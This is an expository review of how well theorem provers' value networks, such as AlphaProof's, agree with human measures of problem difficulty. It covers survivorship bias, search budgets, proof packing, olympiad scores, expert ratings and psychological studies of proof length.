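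Human ideas can influence *Aristotle*'s estimates more directly. It started from a pretrained large language model, and its prompt can include an informal proof of the theorem. The model estimates the value from the same prompt, with only a task marker changed. A hard theorem could therefore be scored as easy because the prompt contains a proof, just as it would look easier to a student who had seen the answer. A fair comparison with human ratings would have to leave the informal proof out or show it to the raters too.

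### Learning only from proofs that were found

AlphaProof's value head never learns from failed attempts, so its estimates suffer from survivorship bias even for goals that have proofs. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed a selection.

Suppose the network can't distinguish between 100 goals. Half have a proof of 4 tactics and half need 20, so the average is 12. The search finds proofs for 80% of the first half and 10% of the second. The training data then contain 40 proofs of length 4 and 5 of length 20, with an average of 5.8, and the network learns to predict roughly this length for every goal. If a later version of the prover succeeds on 95% and 60%, the average rises to 10.2. The network's difficulty estimate then rises because the prover has improved, even though search effort has fallen and human difficulty hasn't changed. A stronger prover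 also finds shorter proofs for goals it could already prove, which lowers the average. Experiments would have to determine which effect is larger, for example by comparing checkpoints saved during training.

The bias should be worst for goals that resemble easy ones but that the prover usually fails to prove. Many one-line statements in number theory look like exercises, but some of them are open problems. AlphaProof's critic learns only from the exercises, so it should score the open problems as much easier than a mathematician would. Its scores should match human judgments better among problems it can solve than among those it can't.

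Other provers do learn from failure. *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues, 2018) describes rlCoP, a prover for first-order logic that builds proofs from very small inference steps. If it finds a proof, each position along the way gets the label 0.99ᵈ, where d is the number of inferences left. If it finds none within its limit (200,000 inferences in most of the experiments), every position gets 0. The resulting score mixes the chance of success with the length of the proof. A score of 0.5 could mean that the prover is certain to find a proof 69 inferences away, or that it has an even chance of finishing immediately.

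Zombori, Urban and Brown (2020), in *Prolog Technology Reinforcement Learning Prover*, rebuilt this system as plCoP. Its policy learns only from searches that found a proof, because it shouldn't imitate steps that a search tried often without success. Its value function is still trained towards 0 on failed searches, to steer later searches elsewhere. AlphaProof discards failed searches when training both its policy and its value function. In plCoP, training the policy only on successful searches, together with training on every step of each proof found, raised the number of problems proved by 31% on a benchmark of 2,003 problems.

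*Aristotle* also includes some failures. Its value function trains on states from successful proofs and on nearby states that the search disproved or failed to prove "after significant effort". The developers keep only nontrivial successful proofs, so the easiest goals are underrepresented as well. A critic trained this way has learned to tell good states from bad ones near moderately hard proofs, but it may be less good at telling an easy theorem from a very hard one.

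### The budget and the policy behind a label

Whether a goal is labelled as unproved depends on how long the prover tried. The size of the search budget can change which of two goals looks harder, as well as how optimistic or pessimistic the estimates are overall.

One hypothetical proof is routine and takes 30 tactics. The policy always proposes the right tactic, and each simulation completes one step. Two other proofs are short, but each depends on an unlikely tactic. Each simulation has a 1% chance of finding the first short proof and a 0.1% chance of finding the second. If the simulations are independent, the chances of finding each of the three proofs are as follows.

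| Goal | 20 simulations | 100 simulations | 1,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine proof of 30 tactics | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Short proof, 1% chance per simulation | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Short proof, 0.1% chance per simulation | 2% | 10% | 63% |

The routine proof gets the worst label of the three with 20 simulations and the best with 100. A critic trained on small budgets should therefore rate long, routine goals as hard, while one trained on larger budgets should give low scores only to goals that need an unexpected step, which is closer to what mathematicians usually mean by a hard problem. Larger budgets should thus improve the agreement, provided that the tactics to which the policy assigns low probability are also the ones that surprise people. But with a very large budget, nearly every provable goal gets the label 1, so the labels are little help in measuring difficulty.

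The policy matters even more, since training raises its chance of proving some kinds of goals but not others. Li and colleagues make this dependence explicit by defining their process critic as an estimate of the chance that the current policy will reach a proof from a given state. If the policy is trained mainly on inequalities, the labels for inequalities rise and those for graph theory stay the same.

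An experiment with rlCoP gives some evidence that a value function depends on the policy it is trained with. After 20 rounds of training the two together, the prover solved 1,235 of the 2,003 problems. When Kaliszyk and colleagues replaced its value function with the best one from a run that trained only the value function, it solved 1,144. The replacement came from a weaker prover that had found fewer proofs, so poorer data may explain part of the loss. But if a value function measured a fixed property of mathematical statements, one would expect it to transfer better.

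The same dependence can appear within a single search. *LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict the dollar cost of proving each open goal. The model reads the goal and 40 examples from earlier runs, then picks one of seven price bands. As the search tries ways of proving the goal, it combines this prediction with their actual costs using a geometric mean. If the prediction is 5 cents and counts as much as two attempts, then two attempts that cost 40 cents each raise the estimate to 14 cents. Whatever the language model has absorbed from people about difficulty affects the starting estimate, but its influence shrinks as the prover's own costs accumulate.

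### Work hidden inside a single tactic

AlphaProof's two-tactic proof of Problem 2 from the 2020 IMO can be compared directly with human performance. According to the IMO, 138 of that year's 616 contestants (22%) got the full seven points on this problem, and 291 got none. The mean score was 2.2, the third lowest of the six problems.

The step count misses this difficulty, most of which is inside the second tactic. The first one applies the weighted inequality of means, with a, b, c and d serving both as the numbers and as their weights, which gives

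aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d²

It remains to show that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · (a² + b² + c² + d²) < 1

Since the four numbers add up to 1, the right-hand side equals (a + b + c + d)³. A person can compare the two sides one square at a time. Because b ≥ d, for instance,

a² · (a + 2b + 3c + 4d) ≤ a² · (a + 3b + 3c + 3d)

and the ordering of the numbers gives similar bounds for the terms with b², c² and d². The four right-hand sides add up to the expansion of (a + b + c + d)³ without its products of three different numbers, such as 6abc. These are positive, so the inequality is strict.

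AlphaProof does all of this with one call of `nlinarith`. With a separate tactic for each of the four comparisons and one for the final expansion, the proof would have six tactics and its value would be −6. The first tactic also contains five small calls to another automatic procedure, `linarith`, to check that certain numbers aren't negative, and these calls don't count as steps. A contestant has to find the four comparisons, or something equivalent. That year 129 contestants scored exactly two points and only 29 scored between three and six, so many of the 129 probably found the same part of the solution and couldn't finish it.

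Training encourages AlphaProof to pack its proofs like this, because each tactic reduces the reward by one point, however much work it does within the time limit. The other proofs that Hubert and colleagues print include long chains of reasoning written as a single `exact`. Reinforcement learning should therefore move the step counts further from those of human proofs. The value network should underestimate human difficulty most for inequalities and algebra, where Lean's automation is strong.

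This prediction is about the labels, which the network may not reproduce. If a critic's estimate doesn't account for the trick in Problem 2, it might be 15 steps instead of 2. That would be wrong about the proof but closer to the difficulty contestants experienced, so a less accurate critic could agree better with people.

In systems with little automation, the error goes the other way. Lample and colleagues also built an environment for mathematical identities in which every step applies a simple rule. Their prover needed 117 steps there for

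tan(3x) · (1 − 3 tan² x) = 3 tan x − tan³ x

A student who knows the formula for the tangent of a sum can derive this identity in a few lines. The identity would rank as far harder than the olympiad problem on a remaining-steps estimate, because the size of a step differs so much between the two systems.

Measuring code length only partly solves the problem. Jain and colleagues count a proof's Lean tokens, so packing several arguments into one line doesn't make the proof count as shorter. They still warn that a single `nlinarith` call is short but shows the reader none of the mathematics. They also predict length separately from search effort. A critic with both estimates could recognize a goal that has a short proof but takes a lot of search to prove, as many olympiad inequalities do.

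### Encoding and the library

Some ideas are easy to explain to a person but laborious to write in Lean. A combinatorics problem may describe a game, a colouring or a walk across a grid that a child could follow. The formal version of a game has to define the moves, the strategies and what it means to win, and each step of the proof has to deal with those definitions. AlphaProof's translator had its lowest success rate in combinatorics, where it correctly translated only 33% of the problems from the IMO set, compared with 81% in algebra and 77% in number theory. The experts who translated the 2024 problems by hand also failed to formalize Problem 5, a combinatorics problem, within the first day.

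A remaining-steps estimate counts this bookkeeping as part of the proof, so it should overstate human difficulty for problems whose solution is a simple picture or strategy. Survivorship bias has the opposite effect, because a prover that seldom solves such problems learns only from the few with short proofs. Even if the two effects cancel on average, the estimate could still rank individual problems quite differently from how a human would.

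The library's contents affect the estimate in a similar way. When Hubert and colleagues developed AlphaProof, Mathlib lacked so much olympiad geometry, including incircles and congruence, that many problems were impractical to state. They left geometry out of their IMO benchmark and used a separate system for it. They also added about 100 elementary theorems and some tactics for common manipulations, many of which are now part of Mathlib. Each addition can replace several proof steps with one, so a critic trained after the change should give a lower estimate of difficulty for the affected goals. Contestants would find those goals as hard as before because they don't use Mathlib.

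Training can partly make up for a library with few relevant lemmas. *Aristotle* reports that when new definitions have few supporting lemmas, the prover must build everything from long chains of basic commands. Retraining on its own attempts at a problem teaches it to produce these chains more reliably. The search then takes less compute, but the proof may be just as long. In areas that Mathlib covers poorly, a provability estimate should therefore rise with retraining, whereas a remaining-steps estimate may stay too high until someone adds the missing lemmas.

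### Provers that learned without human proofs

If training on human writing brings a critic's scores closer to human judgment, provers that never saw any should agree with people less. Kaliszyk and colleagues' rlCoP is one of two older systems that come close to this condition. It learns from its own searches and uses decision trees instead of a neural network. The trees receive patterns of symbols from the formulas and simple measurements such as the number of open goals and their total size. Any agreement with human ratings would have to come from the mathematics itself or from surface features such as length, since long formulas look hard to people too. Formula size is therefore the first explanation to check before crediting such a system with a sense of difficulty.

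Wu, Walder and colleagues (2021), in *TacticZero*, trained a neural prover for the proof assistant HOL4 using only the statements of theorems. One of its networks gives every goal a score meant to represent how easy it is to prove. Training has no labels for this score and instead adjusts it according to the reward that follows when the prover chooses to work on a set of goals. The prover loses 5 points if it fails to finish within 50 steps. It gains 5 points for a proof if its past success rate on the theorem is above average and 15 otherwise, so its own results determine which theorems count as difficult.

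TacticZero's scores are also hard to read as estimates of difficulty. To judge a set of goals that it must prove together, it adds up their scores, which are logarithms of odds. Three goals that each have odds of 7 to 1 get combined odds of 343 to 1, although proving all three can't be easier than proving one. Training can compensate by pushing the scores down, and the prover still proved 132 of 268 test theorems, against 112 for three conventional provers combined. But the scores only have to lead to good choices, so there is no reason to expect them to match a human scale.

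TacticZero had no human proofs to copy, and its proofs can differ from human ones in both method and length. One example is the theorem that if two lists correspond element by element, they still do after the first n elements are removed from each. The human author split the lists at position n and treated the case where n exceeds their length separately, which took about twelve tactics. TacticZero used induction on n and then on the first list, which took seven. A critic trained on the human proof would therefore learn to predict a longer proof for this theorem than one trained on TacticZero's.

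Human choices influence both systems. People chose and stated the theorems, and TacticZero may cite only lemmas that come earlier in the human-made library. Machines also limited the selection of problems before training. The problems for rlCoP were theorems that other automated provers had already proved, and those for TacticZero were known to be provable with its small set of tactics. Both sets lacked theorems that people had proved but programs couldn't, which would be the most informative about a gap between people and programs.

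If AlphaProof's scores matched human ratings better than those of rlCoP or TacticZero, the cause could be human text, but it could also be AlphaProof's far larger size or its different proof language. A cleaner comparison would train two copies of one prover, one with the text and one without. But an untrained network that writes its own tactics would almost never produce a valid one, which is why Lample and colleagues first trained their policy on existing proofs. rlCoP and TacticZero avoid this problem by choosing from a fixed list of tactics or inferences. In Lean, an experimenter would probably have to train both copies on human proofs and deprive one of only the prose, which contains the explicit remarks about difficulty.

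## How human difficulty is measured

Comparing a critic's scores with human difficulty requires a measure of human difficulty, and the available measures sometimes give different results for the same problem. Success rates, scores and solving times measure experienced difficulty, which is how people fared when they tried the problem. Expert ratings measure judged difficulty, which is how hard an expert thinks the problem is. A critic's score is more like an expert rating, since the critic scores a goal before anyone has proved it. But the critic's training labels are mostly outcomes of attempts, so its scores could plausibly agree with either kind of measure.

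### Points at the olympiad

The average score on each IMO problem is an obvious measure of human difficulty to try, because the results are public, they come from hundreds of well-prepared students, and developers also test provers on IMO problems. Contestants get three problems a day and four and a half hours to solve them, and each problem is worth up to seven points.

Evan Chen, who trains olympiad students, has published his own difficulty ratings for these problems. Chen (2025), in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, explains why the averages can mislead, using two problems from 2017. Problem 2 asked for all functions f with

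f(f(x)f(y)) + f(x + y) = f(xy)

and contestants averaged 2.304 points. On Problem 3, about a hunter and a rabbit, they averaged 0.042, the equivalent of one complete solution for every 167 contestants. Chen nevertheless gives the two problems the same rating. The marking scheme for Problem 2 awarded a point for little more than naming some of the solutions, and he saw many students collect four or five points for work he thought deserved almost none. The problem also used up their time, so few of them made a serious attempt at Problem 3.

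Chen's evidence about Problem 3 is anecdotal, as he says. The committee that selects the problems thought it medium-hard, and some team leaders voted to use it in an easier position. Chen solved it without paper in a shopping mall, and many of his students have solved it when he gave it to them by itself. If he is right, the average score on Problem 3 mostly reflects the problem before it.

Counting complete solutions instead of points would remove the effect of generous marking but not of time pressure. The strength of the contestants also varies from year to year. And because the organizers put the hardest problems last on each day, a problem's position predicts its score independently of its mathematics. It is therefore best to compare a critic's scores with human results among problems in the same position.

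### Success rates on a common scale

A success rate depends on who took the test. If half the contestants in a contest for young pupils solve one question, and half of those in a contest for advanced students solve another, the second question is harder. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, corrects for this by estimating people's abilities and the difficulty of the questions together.

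Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, use a version that allows for guessing. The probability that a person with ability θ solves a question with difficulty b is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where c is the chance of guessing the answer. Take a multiple-choice question with five options, so that c is 0.2, and a difficulty of 1. A student whose ability is also 1 has a 60% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 90% for a student with an ability of 3, and 30% for one with an ability of −1, who is mostly guessing.

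Suppose that neither contest question allows guessing, and that every pupil has an ability of 0 and every advanced student an ability of 2. The questions then have difficulties of 0 and 2, and only about 12% of the pupils would have solved the advanced question.

Easy2Hard-Bench contains nearly 4,000 problems from American mathematics contests, with difficulties rescaled from 0 to 1. A question about how many cupcakes two people can frost together in five minutes gets 0.13. One about how many distinct integers a 16 × 16 table can contain, if no row or column has more than four different ones, gets 0.78. The contests publish the share of contestants who solved each problem but not individual answers, so comparisons between contests depend partly on what the model assumes about the contestants' abilities.

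The selection of problems is a bigger limitation for studying provers. Ding and colleagues left out proof questions and kept only problems whose answer is a single expression that a program can check. The labels therefore measure how hard it is to find an answer rather than how hard it is to prove a statement, which is a prover's task.

Two other parts of the collection, on programming problems and chess puzzles, also take their labels from human performance. Ding and colleagues treat each attempt as a game between a person and a problem and rate both with Glicko-2, a refinement of the Elo system. A puzzle's rating rises when a strong player fails to solve it and falls when a weak player solves it. The system also accounts for players' improvement over time.

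For the remaining three parts, Ding and colleagues fitted the same kind of statistical model to the results of thousands of language models from a public leaderboard. The resulting difficulty labels cover GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and two sets of science and common-sense questions. If we used these labels to measure human difficulty, we would be comparing one machine with many others.

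To check them, Ding and colleagues showed 50 people pairs of problems, asked which of the two was harder, and took the majority view of five people on each pair. They report good agreement with the labels, especially on GSM8K. On the other two sets, many participants said they couldn't easily rank the pairs. Because the survey asked for opinions, it compared the models' results with judged difficulty rather than with how often people fail. The source of the labels affects later experiments. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, predicted the contest labels from language models' activations with a rank correlation of about 0.88, compared with about 0.58 for the GSM8K labels.

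A simpler option is MATH, a collection of contest-style problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Ding and colleagues call this scale coarse. When Lugoloobi and Russell removed everything below level 3 from a training set of 12,000 MATH problems, 8,890 remained, so almost three-quarters of the problems share three labels. These labels can't be used to test whether a critic correctly orders two problems within the same level.

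### What experts think is hard

Chen's ratings, known as MOHS, run from 0 to 60 in steps of 5, though he seldom goes above 50. He ties the scale to problem positions at the IMO. A problem rated 5 is the easiest that could appear there, one rated 25 fits comfortably as the second problem of a day, and one rated 40 is too hard for that position. Perhaps five contestants would solve a problem rated 50.

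He rates problems for well-trained students. A problem that is routine for anyone who knows the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means can get a 0, even though many students arrive at the IMO without knowing that inequality. Tedious details and traps that cause mistakes raise the rating. Having several different solutions lowers it, because a contestant needs to find only one.

Chen says that judging difficulty by the length of the solution is a common mistake. He still gives length some weight, because someone in the contest will usually happen to find a short enough solution, however well hidden it is. A provability estimate should be closer to his view than a remaining-steps estimate, because extra routes to a proof improve the prover's chances even when none is shorter.

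Chen gives a difficulty rating of 25 to the second problem of the 2020 IMO, the inequality that AlphaProof proved in two tactics. That rating is the third highest among that year's six problems, which is consistent with the problem having the third-lowest mean score.

MOHS can't show how well experts predict what other people find hard, because Chen consults the contest results when he rates a problem. He solved the first problem of the 2005 IMO immediately but suspected that others would struggle with it. The results showed that students from many top countries had missed it, so he gave it a 20, which is high for a first problem. When he can explain a low average, as with the hunter and the rabbit problem, he overrules the statistics. He also thinks that the selection committee tends to underestimate difficulty after spending days or weeks with the same problems. Measuring experts' accuracy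 would require predictions made before the contest, and preferably results from students who got each problem separately.

Whether raters have solved a problem themselves also affects their ratings. In *FAQs for Subjective Ratings (MOHs)*, a post on the Art of Problem Solving forum, another rater reports ratings consistently 4.5 points below Chen's on problems the rater had solved, and an average of 6.7 points above Chen's on problems the rater could not solve. The 11.2-point difference is more than two steps on the scale. Some of it probably comes from selection, since people tend to solve the problems that suit them. But a study that asks mathematicians to rate goals should at least record which ones they have proved.

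The same rater studied Chen's ratings to develop an intuition for the scale, so the two sets of ratings are not independent. AoPS Wiki's *Competition ratings* uses its own scale, from 1 to 10, but it invites contributions from experienced contestants, who may well know MOHS too. Chen has had second thoughts about publishing his ratings. In *MOHS was a mistake* (2024), he writes that arguments about problem difficulty are the clearest case he has seen of his students being unable to think clearly about part of their identity.

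### The noise ceiling

If raters disagree, even a perfect predictor of difficulty can't match all their ratings. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation any predictor could reach with those ratings. In the following invented example, two mathematicians rank five goals from easiest (1) to hardest (5).

| Invented ranks | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
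| Rater B | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.6. If each rating is the goal's true difficulty plus the rater's own error, and the errors are independent and about equally large for both raters, then true difficulty explains 60% of the variance in each rater's answers. A predictor that matched the true difficulty exactly would then have a correlation of √0.6, or 0.77, with either rater, which can serve as a ceiling for other predictors.

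Averaging the two raters cancels some of their errors. The reliability of the average, meaning the share of its variance that comes from true difficulty, is

2 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75

so the ceiling rises to √0.75, or 0.87. With ten such raters it would be 0.97. A critic that had a correlation of 0.6 with the average of the two raters would look mediocre on a scale that ends at 1, but it would have reached about 70% of what is possible.

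In practice, five goals are far too few. With five goals, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.6 runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.97, and the ceiling is just as uncertain. Shared errors are a subtler problem. Two algebraists might both overrate the difficulty of combinatorics, or both remember Chen's ratings. Their agreement would then raise the ceiling without making their ratings more accurate about what other people find hard.

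Success rates are noisy for a different reason, namely that each person either solves a problem or doesn't. *JustLogic* (2025), a benchmark of deductive reasoning for language models, includes a trial in which 18 people each answered seven questions, one for each proof size from 1 to 7. Their accuracy was 56% at size 2 and 83% at size 7, with no measurable decline as proofs got larger. A single answer changes each figure by almost 6 percentage points, so the paper draws no conclusion about whether larger proofs are harder for people.

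### Proof length and difficulty in formal logic

Psychologists have tested whether conclusions that need longer proofs are harder for people to reach. They use small logical systems in which a computer can find the shortest proof, so these experiments are the closest human counterpart to testing a value network's estimate of how many proof steps remain.

Strannegård, Ulfsbäcker and colleagues (2010), in *Reasoning Processes in Propositional Logic*, asked eight computer science students to decide whether each of 80 formulas was a tautology (true whatever the truth values of its parts), with 45 seconds per formula. The researchers also designed proof systems with limits that imitate human memory. The time students took to answer correctly correlated with the length of the shortest proof in these systems, at 0.89 for tautologies and 0.87 for the other formulas.

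The relationship was weaker in a richer logic. *Reasoning About Truth in First-Order Logic* (Strannegård, Engström and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which ten students judged whether sentences were true of 50 small coloured graphs. Each graph came with one sentence, such as "some yellow node has no edges leading out of it", written in symbols. A program found the smallest proof of each answer in a system that limited formulas to eight symbols, as a stand-in for the limits of working memory. The table gives the correlations of several measures with the students' median time on correct answers and with the share who answered correctly.

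| Measure | Time, true sentences | Time, false sentences | Accuracy, true sentences | Accuracy, false sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 0.35 | 0.63 | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| Number of quantifiers | 0.42 | 0.73 | −0.22 | −0.05 |
| Number of negations | 0.15 | 0.12 | −0.33 | −0.56 |
| Steps in the shortest proof | 0.49 | 0.76 | −0.21 | 0.13 |
| Total length of formulas in the proof | 0.54 | 0.76 | −0.24 | 0.07 |

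The two proof measures had about the strongest correlations with time, but they hardly predicted which sentences students got wrong, which negations predicted better. A remaining-steps critic might therefore match solving times well and success rates badly, so a study that used only times or only success rates would get a misleading answer. A study also has to rule out simple features of the text, because for false sentences, counting the quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists") predicted time almost as well as working out the whole proof.

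The recorded times leave out everyone who answered incorrectly. This is the same survivorship bias as in AlphaProof's training data, and it hides the difficulty of problems that only the quickest students solve. Strannegård and colleagues also acknowledge that proof size reflects the effort of checking a proof, not of finding it. These tasks took about half a minute on average. At an olympiad, where finding the proof takes most of the time, the relationship could be much weaker.

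Two measures of difficulty can disagree even when both come from students' work. In *Dimensions of Difficulty in Translating Natural Language into First Order Logic*, Barker-Plummer, Cox and Dale (2023) compared how often students' first attempts at an exercise were wrong with how many more attempts they needed to correct the mistake. The two measures generally rose together, but some exercises that students often got wrong at first were easy to correct, and some that fewer students got wrong were hard to correct.

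Difficulty ratings can pick up differences that success rates miss. Yang and Braine (1996), in *Mental Predicate Logic*, gave 64 mostly simple reasoning problems to three groups of 20 people, who made errors less than 3% of the time, so the problems were all about equally easy by success rate. The participants also rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 7, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.8 with the number of inference steps that Braine's theory of reasoning assigned to the problem. When Yang and Braine gave each kind of inference its own weight, the correlation rose to about 0.93. Fitting the weights to the ratings favours a high correlation, but weights fitted to one group's ratings worked almost as well for another group.

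The kind of step also matters in the theory of Lance Rips, a psychologist and a co-author of the 2013 experiment. He proposed that people have mental rules of deduction, some of which often fail to come to mind. *A Logical Design for the Mind?*, a 1996 review by Cosmides and Tooby, reports his estimates that people can always use the rule that combines "A" and "B" into "A and B", but that the rule that goes from "A" to "A or B" is unavailable more than 80% of the time. If each use of a rule is independent, people would complete fewer than 4% of proofs that need two uses of the second rule, but all proofs that need only two uses of the first.

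In this theory, a person's chance of solving a problem is much like a prover's chance of sampling every tactic it needs. Cosmides and Tooby accept that the rules a problem needs broadly account for its difficulty, but they find the mechanism implausible. If rules dropped out at random, they argue, performance would collapse after two or three steps, yet people parse long sentences very reliably. They also object that people often reason differently about problems with the same logical form but different subject matter, which a theory of purely formal rules doesn't explain well.

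Outside the laboratory, Thoft and Gierasimczuk, in *Cognitive Complexity of Logical Reasoning in Games*, studied a deductive version of the game Mastermind on a Dutch learning site for children. They turned the reasoning in each puzzle into formal proofs. Measures taken from natural deduction, a style of proof meant to resemble ordinary argument, agreed with how hard players found the game. The style matters because a Lean proof that relies on powerful automation may resemble human reasoning much less.

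### From the contest problem to the Lean statement

Contest results and expert ratings measure the difficulty of a problem as people read it, whereas a value network scores a formal translation of it. The two can be quite different tasks, even when the translation is correct.

The second problem of the 1962 IMO asks for all real numbers x with

√(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2

A contestant has to discover that the solutions run from −1 up to, but not including, 1 − √31/8 (about 0.304). In the usual Lean version, which *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses as an example, the prover starts with a number x that satisfies the inequality and has to prove that x lies in this range. The prover doesn't have to find the endpoint, and it has to prove only half of the result, because the statement doesn't require every number in the range to be a solution.

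Liu and colleagues call this convention Easy Mode. In Hard Mode, the Lean file has two gaps, one for the answer and one for the proof that it is correct. They had Lean experts rewrite two benchmarks in this way. One of the results, MiniF2F-Hard, has Hard Mode versions of 194 of the 244 miniF2F test problems. In about four-fifths of the test set, then, people had to find an answer that the usual formal statement already contains. The annotators also repaired about 15 statements that didn't match the original problem.

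How much knowing the answer helps depends on the problem. Finding it may be most of the difficulty, as when a contestant has to guess an unexpected formula that is then easy to check by induction. In other problems, the answer may be obvious from the first few cases and all the difficulty is in the proof. Liu and colleagues found that language models correctly answered more than 80% of a set of problems, while formal provers could prove fewer than 10% of them, so for machines the proof is often the harder part.

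The mismatch is worst for the contest labels in Easy2Hard-Bench, because an Easy Mode statement includes the answer and the prover only has to find the proof, which the labels don't cover. A critic's scores for such statements could therefore correlate poorly with the labels even if the critic accurately estimates how hard people would find the proofs.

One solution is to use only problems that originally asked for a proof. That would leave about 50 problems in miniF2F, 79 of the 149 in FIMO (a set drawn from problems proposed for the IMO), and 320 of the 660 in the version of PutnamBench that Liu and colleagues describe. The 2020 inequality would qualify, since contestants and AlphaProof had to prove the same statement. Another solution is to collect new ratings from people who see the answer along with the problem.

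Rewriting the statements in Hard Mode would bring them closer to what contestants faced, but a critic trained on automatic translations may give them scores that mean very little. According to Liu and colleagues, all the automatic methods they know of for translating problems into Lean put the answer in the statement, so the critic's training data would include few or no goals with a gap for the answer. The intermediate goals inside a proof need new ratings, because contests publish results only for whole problems.

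## Do provers fail on the problems that humans find hard?

Developers publish which problems their provers solve, but rarely the scores that their value networks gave those problems. Most of the available evidence therefore compares human difficulty with solve rates. This evidence is indirect because a solve rate depends on much besides the value network, which could in principle have rated every failed problem as easy. *Seed-Prover* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a value network trained to predict the number of remaining steps in geometry proofs. Its errors were large enough to make an extensive search worse, so the developers dropped it. The geometry prover still solved 43 of 50 IMO problems without it.

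### From school exercises to olympiad problems

*miniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) reports early results by difficulty level. The benchmark includes 260 algebra and number theory problems from all five levels of MATH. Zheng, Han and Polu tested GPT-f, a language-model prover from OpenAI, and tidy, a much simpler program that tries a fixed list of tactics in order of priority and learns nothing. The table adds up their results for both subjects and both halves of the benchmark.

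| MATH level | Problems | Proved by GPT-f in Lean | Proved by tidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 36 (72%) | 27 (54%) |
| 2 | 50 | 24 (48%) | 15 (30%) |
| 3 | 50 | 28 (56%) | 14 (28%) |
| 4 | 50 | 20 (40%) | 9 (18%) |
| 5 | 60 | 9 (15%) | 6 (10%) |

GPT-f clearly did worse on the problems that people find hardest. (The reversal at levels 2 and 3 is well within chance for 50 problems each.) But the success rate of tidy falls just as steeply, even though that program has no policy, no critic and no exposure to anything people have written about difficulty. Its proofs averaged fewer than two tactics, so it mostly solved problems that Lean's automatic procedures could finish almost at once, and more of those are at level 1. Zheng and colleagues found a similar limit in GPT-f, which rarely solved anything that needed more than two non-trivial steps. A critic could therefore match the MATH levels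 fairly well just by recognizing which goals have very short proofs.

The choice of problems probably also strengthened the agreement. Zheng and colleagues left out word problems in which most of the work was translating the text into mathematics. Students can find such problems hard, but a prover that receives the finished formula may not.

In Metamath, GPT-f proved only 5 of the same 260 problems: three at level 1, one at level 3 and one at level 5. It failed to prove that ab ≤ 1 if a² + b² = 2, which it proved in Lean with a single call to `nlinarith`. Metamath has no equivalent of this tactic. The problems had the same MATH levels in both experiments, so how well the levels predict a prover's failures depends on the proof language.

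Results on harder contests follow the same broad trend. The Putnam competition has two sessions of six problems, which get harder from first to sixth. *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026) gave a general-purpose language model tools for working in Lean, and the model proved 92 Putnam problems. Of these, 39% were the first in their session and only 3% were the sixth. Seed-Prover, which writes whole proofs without a search tree, proved 85% of past IMO problems from the easiest position on each day, 84% from the middle position and 61% from the hardest.

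The amount of computation a prover needs is a finer measure of difficulty than whether it succeeds. Seed-Prover has three settings, from a light one that takes an hour or two to a heavy one that can take days. The paper *Seed-Prover* lists the setting used and Chen's difficulty rating for eight IMO problems. Three problems are rated 15, and each needed a different setting. A problem rated 5 needed the medium setting, which was also enough for one rated 35. The rank correlation between rating and setting is about 0.43, but this is weak evidence because there are only eight examples and the developers picked them.

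The developers themselves warn that Chen's scale may not match the difficulty of proving a problem in Lean. Some of the hardest miniF2F problems for Seed-Prover came from the AMC 12, an American multiple-choice contest. In one of them, the polynomial

z⁶ − 10z⁵ + Az⁴ + Bz³ + Cz² + Dz + 16

has six positive integer roots, and the task is to find B. A student who knows Vieta's formulas, which relate the coefficients of a polynomial to its roots, sees that the roots add up to 10 and multiply to 16. They must be 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and the rest is arithmetic. In Lean, applying Vieta's formulas was the main obstacle.

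### Problems that one prover couldn't solve

NuminaMath-LEAN, a collection of about 104,000 competition problems, seems to offer a direct comparison between people and a prover. Kimina-Prover, a language model that writes whole Lean proofs, proved 25% of the problems during its training. People wrote Lean proofs for another 11%, and the remaining 64% have no Lean proof. Breen and colleagues treated the three groups as increasingly difficult and tested other systems on 100 problems from each.

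| Group | Ax-Prover | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Claude Sonnet 4 without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved by Kimina-Prover | 81% | 48% | 7% |
| Proved only by people | 47% | 14% | 8% |
| No Lean proof | 26% | 18% | 1% |

The scale is circular for Kimina-Prover, whose failures define the second and third groups, but not for the other systems. Ax-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 both did much better on the problems that Kimina-Prover had solved, so provers tend to succeed on the same problems. The groups don't show whether people also find those problems easy, because they aren't based on contestants' results. A problem belongs to the second group if Kimina-Prover failed to solve it and someone has written a Lean proof. Problems in the third group may have well-known solutions in ordinary language.

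Breen and colleagues also point out that the proofs in the second group are longer, with an average of 155 lines against 98. But people wrote the longer proofs and a program wrote the shorter ones, so some of the difference may be due to style. The third group may also contain false statements, because a language model translated about four-fifths of the whole collection into Lean and some of the translations are faulty. A false statement is impossible to prove, however easy the original problem was.

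### Algebra, number theory and combinatorics

AlphaProof's failure rate depends heavily on the subject. Hubert and colleagues tested it on formal-imo, a set of 258 past IMO problems in algebra (107), number theory (74) and combinatorics (77), with geometry excluded. They measured computation in time on a TPU, Google's chip for neural networks. AlphaProof used tree search alone at the two smaller compute budgets in the table and added test-time reinforcement learning at the two larger ones, generating hundreds of thousands of variants of a problem and training on them.

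| Budget per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

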